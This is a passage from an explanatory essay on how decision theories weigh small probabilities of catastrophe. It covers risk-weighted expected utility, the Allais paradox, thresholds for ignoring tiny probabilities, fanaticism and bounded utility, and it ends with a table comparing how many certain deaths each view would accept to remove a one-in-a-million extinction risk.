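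With the same function, a 1% chance of disaster gets a weight of 1.99%, because the 99% chance of avoiding it gets a weight of 0.99² = 0.9801. In general, a worst outcome with probability p gets a weight of

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

| Probability of the worst outcome | Its weight | Weight ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 19% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1.99 |
| 1 in a million | Just under 2 in a million | Just under 2 |

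The weight is at most double the probability, which is a small adjustment when the estimated probability of a catastrophe could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

A steeper function such as r(p) = p^100 would multiply the weight of a tiny risk by about 100, but a person with that function would rather have 37 birds for certain than a 99% chance of 100. Other functions, such as r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^(2/3), avoid this absurdity. This function gives a worst outcome with probability p a weight of p^(2/3), which is 100 times p when p is one in a million. A person with this function would value a 50% chance of 100 birds at 37, which is only moderately cautious. This weighting is nearly the same as Farmer's, but splitting one accident into ten versions doesn't change the result, because Buchak's formula uses the total chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome.

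Her theory can therefore give rare catastrophes a great deal of extra weight, but not absolute priority. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows that no strictly increasing function from 0 to 1 will make the worst outcome outweigh everything else. He gives the worst outcome this priority by letting the weights rise to infinity, for example with −ln(1 − p). The option with the better worst case is then always preferred, however unlikely that worst case is. If two options share the same worst case, the choice between them depends on the other outcomes and the probabilities.

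Even in a tie, this function is extremely cautious. A society using it would give up 5% of the utility it gets by surviving to cut the chance of extinction from two in a million to one in a million. A society that maximised expected utility would give up about 0.0001%. The change also breaks two of Buchak's axioms, which are meant to stop any outcome from having infinite weight.

### The price of weighting probabilities

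The best-known objection concerns a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. In a version with numbered tickets, like the one Ahmed uses in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, one ticket is drawn out of 100.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
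| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Under the sure-thing principle, a result that is the same whatever you choose should not affect your choice, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Expected utility theory implies the same thing for any utility function.

Buchak's theory permits the popular choices. If r(p) = p² and $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million, the four gambles score 1, 0.9901, 0.0121 and 0.02, so the first ranks above the second and the fourth above the third. Buchak thinks these preferences are reasonable and that the sure-thing principle is too strict.

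Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, doubt that Buchak's theory produces the Allais preferences. A million dollars is itself a kind of gamble, since nobody knows what life it will lead to. They argue that the theory applies only when analysts describe outcomes fully enough to remove this uncertainty, and that it then has difficulty accounting for the preferences.

Sequential choices raise a different problem. Suppose the person who prefers A to B can get a small gift for first learning whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If it is, A is worth 1, while B offers a 10 in 11 chance of 2 and is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, so she would switch to B. If she foresees this, she will see the offer as the gift plus B, and because she prefers A, she will refuse both the gift and the information. But she could have done better by accepting the gift and sticking with A. The philosopher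 Rachael Briggs uses a case like this to argue that such preferences are irrational.

Buchak has two replies, which suit different views of what a person is. If a person is a series of momentary selves, today's self can't choose for tomorrow's, so she can't choose today to have both the gift and A. The best she can do is refuse the gift. Two selves, like two people, can each act sensibly and still end up with a result that both think is worse than another. If a person is instead a single agent over time, she can take the gift, decide to keep A, and follow her plan.

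The second reply suits individuals better than governments, which can rarely bind their successors. A government that weighted risks this way might refuse a free survey because it expected a later government to misuse the results. The earlier argument that information can't have negative value, since anyone can ignore it, would no longer hold. Buchak also accepts that her theory makes decisions harder to simplify, because how much one part of a plan contributes can depend on what happens in the rest.

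### When caution makes extinction look better

Giving the worst case extra weight doesn't always favour preventing extinction. Pettigrew shows this with a model of four possible futures, measuring value in years of extremely happy life and counting misery as negative. The last column gives the weight of each future when r(p) = p^1.5. With this moderate aversion to risk, the birdwatcher would value a 50% chance of 100 birds as much as 35 birds for certain.

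| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | About 1.5 in 10 million |

A charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 makes the other three futures more likely, in proportion to their probabilities. Expected value rises by about a billion happy years. But risk-weighted value falls, because risk weighting gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one. By this measure, a slightly higher chance of extinction would count as an improvement.

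This result comes mostly from the theory's neglect of an unlikely, very good outcome. The theory weights the miserable future at only 1.5 times its probability, but it weights the happy future at about 1/300 of its probability.

Pettigrew doesn't advocate extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that the model measures value wrongly or that acts shouldn't be judged only by their consequences, and he takes no side. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) objects that even a very cautious person might do better to reduce the risks humanity will face. This is a good reply to the practical conclusion, because in Pettigrew's model, removing 1% of the probability of the miserable future is worth over a thousand times as much as raising the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000.

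Pettigrew also asks whose attitude to risk should guide a decision that affects many people. He imagines a climber leading a group of eight who are roped together. Five would accept the danger of the next section and three would not, but she can't ask them. He thinks she should turn back. Under Buchak's stricter principle, someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens would reject the risk. In his weaker version, cautious people's attitudes count for more but don't always prevail. This supports some extra caution when officials impose a risk of disaster on others.

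### Ignoring very small probabilities

The opposite proposal, to count very improbable cases as impossible, goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the early 18th century. He proposed it to solve a puzzle about a game he had invented. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, although half of all games pay just $2.

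According to Kosonen, Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability was 1 in 10,000, and Condorcet's was 1 in 144,768. In 2014 Nicholas Smith argued that people may ignore small enough probabilities but don't have to. In 2019 Bradley Monton argued that they ought to ignore them, with each person setting their own threshold. His is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Buffon would therefore ignore a one-in-a-million catastrophe that Monton would count in full.

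A problem with a simple threshold is that a risk above it can be split into risks that fall below it. Suppose a laboratory has a 1-in-2,000 chance of starting a pandemic, which is above Buffon's line. If an analyst lists fifty ways this could happen, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, an official could ignore them all.

Dividing a risk among people has the same effect. Kosonen imagines someone firing into the air at a celebration. Suppose 40,000 people are watching, and the falling bullet has a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting each of them. Each person's risk is below Buffon's line, and each gets a few seconds of excitement from the shot. But the chance that the bullet hits somebody is 80%.

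Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a better version called tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme cases at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. With Buffon's line, an official would ignore 1 in 10,000 of the laboratory's risk and count the remaining 4 in 10,000, no matter how the analyst listed the causes.

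Tail discounting doesn't help if fifty laboratories each impose a 1-in-100,000 risk and every director decides alone. Smith and Monton think people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This is sensible, but somebody must decide which choices to group.

Kosonen examines several repairs and finds that the more plausible ones, including tail discounting, still violate independence. An agent who follows them is therefore vulnerable to a money pump, even if the agent evaluates similar choices together. The following example has the same structure.

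1. There is a one in three chance of heavy snow this winter. If it comes, a town will face a 1-in-5,000 chance of a deadly flood. That is above Buffon's line, so the town will then buy an expensive barrier.
2. In autumn, the chance of the flood is only 1 in 15,000. The town ignores it and regards a future purchase of the barrier as a waste.
3. The town therefore pays a small fee in autumn for a contract that forbids it to buy the barrier.

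The town could have had the same result without paying anything by not buying the barrier in winter. It could avoid the fee by making a plan and sticking to it, but Kosonen argues that this approach leads to untenable results when people also ignore small probabilities. She concludes that these problems undermine the view as a theory of rational choice.

Any exact cutoff for ignoring small probabilities also leads to strange choices near the cutoff. An official who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would rather remove a 1-in-9,999 chance of one death than a 1-in-10,001 chance that everyone dies.

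A high probability threshold would also rule out many ordinary precautions. The risk of dying on one car journey is far below 1 in 10,000, but people sensibly wear seat belts. *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) argues that it is hard to find a view that dismisses efforts to protect the long-term future without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

The result also depends on which probability an official compares with the threshold below which risks are ignored. The chance of a disaster this century may be well above that threshold even if the chance that one particular programme prevents it is below. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that even people who ignore small probabilities can have reason to care about the far future.

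### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Someone who never ignores small probabilities, and who sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, can be accused of fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas show how hard fanaticism is to avoid with the example of a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap the ticket for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by 0.1% of its current value.

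| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. There are three possible responses to this problem, and Beckstead and Thomas find a serious drawback in each.

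- Accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, which they call recklessness.
- Refuse at some point. Then there is a tiny fall in probability that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for. They call this timidity.
- Deny that a series of improvements must end with something better than it began with. This means giving up transitivity.

The same puzzle arises for harm. Start with one certain death, and at every step multiply the deaths by ten while making them 0.1% less likely. After about 13,800 steps, the probability is one in a million. If each step makes things worse, the final prospect must be worse than one certain death.

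By then, however, the number of deaths has 13,800 digits. If at most 8 billion people could die, the toll could grow by only 0.17% a step, and counting 100 trillion future lives would raise this only to 0.23%. Each step is then a close trade, and someone could reject one without seeming unreasonable. The paradox is a problem for any general theory of value, but it gives less reason to doubt judgements about real catastrophes than the devil's tickets suggest.

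Buchak's way of weighting risks does not avoid fanaticism. It still gives small probabilities some weight, so a large enough outcome can always make up for its low probability.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022. Kosonen sets out one of his arguments, which relies on uncertainty about the rest of the world. Suppose one option saves one person for certain, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 10,000. Distant events that neither option affects will also save or end lives, and their net effect is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose the size of this net effect follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2,000 lives.

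1. The chance that the total, including those distant events, is at least zero is 50.025% with the safe option and 50.050% with the risky one. The risky option is also at least as likely to reach every other total. It therefore seems better overall.
2. If it is better when nobody knows what happened far away, it must be better for at least one thing that could have happened there.
3. What happens far away should not affect which option is better here. So the risky option is better, full stop.

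In this example the risky option also saves more people on average, so it is unsurprising that it comes out ahead. But the argument works for any probability, however small, if the distant uncertainty is wide enough and the potential benefit is large enough.

Kosonen replies that the first two steps conflict with fanaticism itself. Suppose the prizes in Bernoulli's game are lives saved, and a second game always saves one more life than the first. The reasoning in step 1 implies that the second game is better. But a fanatic would rather play the first game than save any finite number of lives, including whatever number the second game turns out to save. The reasoning in step 2 then implies that the second game is not better. Anyone who accepts both steps must therefore reject fanaticism, so the steps can't be used to prove it. Wilkinson might have other reasons for his conclusion, and Kosonen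 considers the debate unresolved.

### Putting a limit on how bad things can be

Fanaticism disappears if utility is bounded, meaning there are limits to how good or bad an outcome can be. Kosonen notes that standard versions of the axioms already imply that utility is bounded. If utility had no upper limit, someone could design a version of Bernoulli's game with infinite expected utility. Any chance of playing it, however small, would be better than any ordinary outcome, which would violate continuity.

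For catastrophes, what matters is the lower limit. Suppose an official treats N deaths as

N / (1 + N / 1 billion)

times as bad as one. For small accidents this hardly differs from counting deaths, but no disaster can be as bad as a billion single deaths. A one-in-a-million catastrophe can then never justify sacrificing more than about 1,000 lives, however many future generations it would prevent.

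The limit has the disturbing implication that the official should prefer a 50% chance of extinction to 2 billion certain deaths. By this formula, 2 billion certain deaths are as bad as 667 million single deaths, while a coin toss that will kill either all 8 billion people or nobody is only as bad as 444 million. A higher limit would just move the problem to larger numbers, where it would still matter to anyone who counted future people. The limit also conflicts with the idea that disasters should count for more than the sum of their deaths, because the extra weight has to fade as the toll approaches the limit.

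Beckstead and Thomas describe another odd result. A happy society believes its past was happy too, but can't rule out an unlikely theory that historians covered up terrible suffering. If the past was happy, the world is already close to the upper limit, and helping everyone now alive would add almost nothing. If the theory is true, there is more room for improvement. The society might therefore do better to help a few people in the unlikely case than to help everyone in the likely one.

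### One chance in a million

The table compares these positions on a one-in-a-million chance that all 8 billion people will die. For each position, it shows the largest number of certain deaths that would be acceptable to remove the risk. All rows but the last count only people now alive.

| Position | Certain deaths worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | None |
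| Expected utility, with badness limited to a billion deaths | About 890 |
| Expected deaths, or ignoring only probabilities below 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 8,000 |
| Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² | About 16,000 |
| Expected utility, with N deaths counting as N^1.2 | 80,000 |
| Buchak's theory with a weight of p^(2/3) for the worst outcome | 800,000 |
| Easwaran's infinite weight on the worst case | Any number below 8 billion |
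| Expected deaths, counting 100 trillion future lives | 100 million |

All of these positions except Buffon's imply that a government should accept one death to prevent the catastrophe, but they differ enormously on how many deaths would be too many. Doubling the weight given to the probability changes that number much less than counting future people does.

An official who isn't sure which position is right might average them, weighting each by how plausible it seems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this brings fanaticism back. If the official gives even a small probability to a theory with no limit on value, and combines the theories by expected utility, a large enough outcome under that theory will outweigh all the other theories.
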